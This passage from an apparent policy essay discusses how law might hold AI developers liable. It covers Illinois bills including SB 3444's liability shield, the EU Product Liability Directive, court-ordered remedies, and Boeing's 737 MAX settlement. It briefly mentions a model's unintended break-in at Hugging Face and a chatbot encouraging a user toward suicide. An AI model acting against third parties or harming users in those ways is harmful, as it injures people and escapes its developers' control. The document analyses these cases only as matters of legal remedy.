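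The shield would also excuse debts that developers could pay. Anthropic could pay a $1 billion loss out of cash, and Weil thinks an insurer would cover ten times that amount. Following a protocol is part of a developer's duty not to harm, but it doesn't repair harm, and the UN principles would still call for a remedy.

Supporters had a reasonable aim, since a shield gives companies a reason to publish their plans and follow them, and developers that fear ruinous lawsuits might hold back useful products. OpenAI, which backed the bill, said the approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. But *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability, who thought the bill set the bar "very low". Lior explained that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's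 state of mind at all.

A fairer way to give safety work legal credit is to treat it as evidence. A developer that tested its model thoroughly is less likely to have been at fault, and a court can consider those tests when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. Weil told AXRP that failing to follow official guidelines could also count as evidence of negligence. The credit depends on what the safety work shows about the particular injury. Following a poor safety protocol wouldn't excuse the developer.

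Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. SB 3261 would have required the largest developers to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, and forbidden them to use or release a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have required large chatbot providers to assess the danger to children and report a child's death or injury to the state within 15 days. Munis reported that developers would be liable for harming children. The plans and reports would not have compensated families, but families could have used them to help prove what a company knew.

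OpenAI soon changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), which reprints an article from the newsletter Transformer, reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state senate in May that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to shared safety standards, and had stayed silent about the shield. Senators sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*.

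Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the governor signed it in July. Miller's reprint describes SB 315 as a continuation of SB 3261, although it shares its title with a third bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, which also went back to the committee on 22 May. SB 315 requires the largest developers to adopt safety frameworks and pay for outside audits of whether they follow them. It deals with preventing large-scale harm and leaves the question of who pays for such harm mostly to other law.

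### New liability rules in Washington and Europe

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description well. The clause may do less for a user whom a chatbot encourages to attempt suicide, because a user is arguably not a third party. It would change the law most if it applied regardless of fault. If developers could avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care, victims would be little better off than under negligence law.

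The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some respects and is already law. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so people injured by older products have to rely on earlier rules. The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. A developer in Europe can't avoid product liability just by calling its chatbot a service, as OpenAI has tried to do in California. It could still argue that a harmful reply is information, which the directive does not count as a product. The victim might answer that the defect is in the system that produced the reply. Courts will have to decide between these arguments, and much of the directive's value to chatbot users depends on their decision.

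Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they don't have to show that the company was careless. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may have to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the injury. These rules would help chatbot users, because the developer holds most of the records.

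The directive treats safety work very differently from SB 3444. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective, but obeying the rules doesn't usually free the company from liability. Releasing a safer version later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so companies needn't fear that every improvement will count as an admission of a defect. The main concession to companies is that they can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This is fair to careful companies on views that require fault, but it removes the incentive Weil most wants, to discover dangers that nobody yet understands.

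The directive provides compensation for harm, so it adds no liability for a catastrophe that nearly happened. It doesn't require developers to buy insurance or member states to set up funds for injured people when the liable party is insolvent, though states may do so.

### Court orders that change what a company does

A court can also order a company to change its conduct, or the company can agree to do so in a settlement. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies, including settlements over tobacco, medicines, civil rights and technology, and concludes that money alone seldom changes a company's behavior for long, especially when the company can easily afford it. For example, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children. That is less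 than one day's revenue for Meta, which took in about $164 billion in 2024.

Chapman and colleagues recommend combining payments with three kinds of order. The first would change the product, for instance by banning an unsafe feature or giving children safer default settings. The second would help users protect themselves, for instance through a complaints system with fixed deadlines. The third would change how the company makes decisions, by requiring a senior compliance officer and an independent monitor with the power to audit. A court could also make the company keep a random group of users on an unchanged version of the product, so that outsiders could measure whether the changes helped. Orders that require only staff training tend to achieve little.

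These recommendations deserve some caution because several of the contributors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies, and because the review draws lessons from past cases without a controlled comparison of companies that did and didn't receive such orders. Still, the central point about deterrence follows from simple arithmetic. If an unsafe feature earns a company $1 billion a year and leads to $375 million in damages, the company can pay its victims in full and still profit from keeping the feature.

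An order to make a product safer can be part of repair, as under the UN principles. But settlements sometimes send money to research or education instead of the people harmed. The 1998 tobacco settlement, for example, funded research on tobacco-related disease and campaigns to stop young people from smoking. A court that approved such a programme in an AI case would have to make sure the programme didn't use up money owed to the plaintiffs.

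### Boeing's separate payments for victims and safety

Boeing's agreement with the US Justice Department in May 2025 separated compensation for past harm from spending on prevention. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the regulator about the aircraft's flight-control software. The agreement required Boeing to put a further $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each person who died, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. It also included a fine of $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid.

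Boeing couldn't reduce the families' $444.5 million by spending more on safety, or skip the safety work because it had paid them. This is an example of the separate-accounts reading. Because the two obligations were separate, nobody had to calculate how much safety improvement would make up for a death.

An earlier agreement shows why the safety part needs enforcing. In January 2021 Boeing promised $500 million for the families and a better programme for preventing fraud. Boeing paid the families, but in 2024, after a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, the department found that the company had broken the agreement by failing to put the programme properly into effect. The department then negotiated a guilty plea that included an independent monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it. The 2025 agreement required only a consultant, whom Boeing would hire.

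The prosecutors did give Boeing credit for the safety spending, dropping the charge in return for the whole package. Many of the families objected because they wanted a trial, and O'Connor doubted that the agreement did enough to hold Boeing to account or protect passengers. But he concluded that he lacked the authority to refuse, and he dismissed the case in November 2025. A family can accept that its compensation is separate from the safety budget and still think that the government gave away a public finding of guilt that the family was owed.
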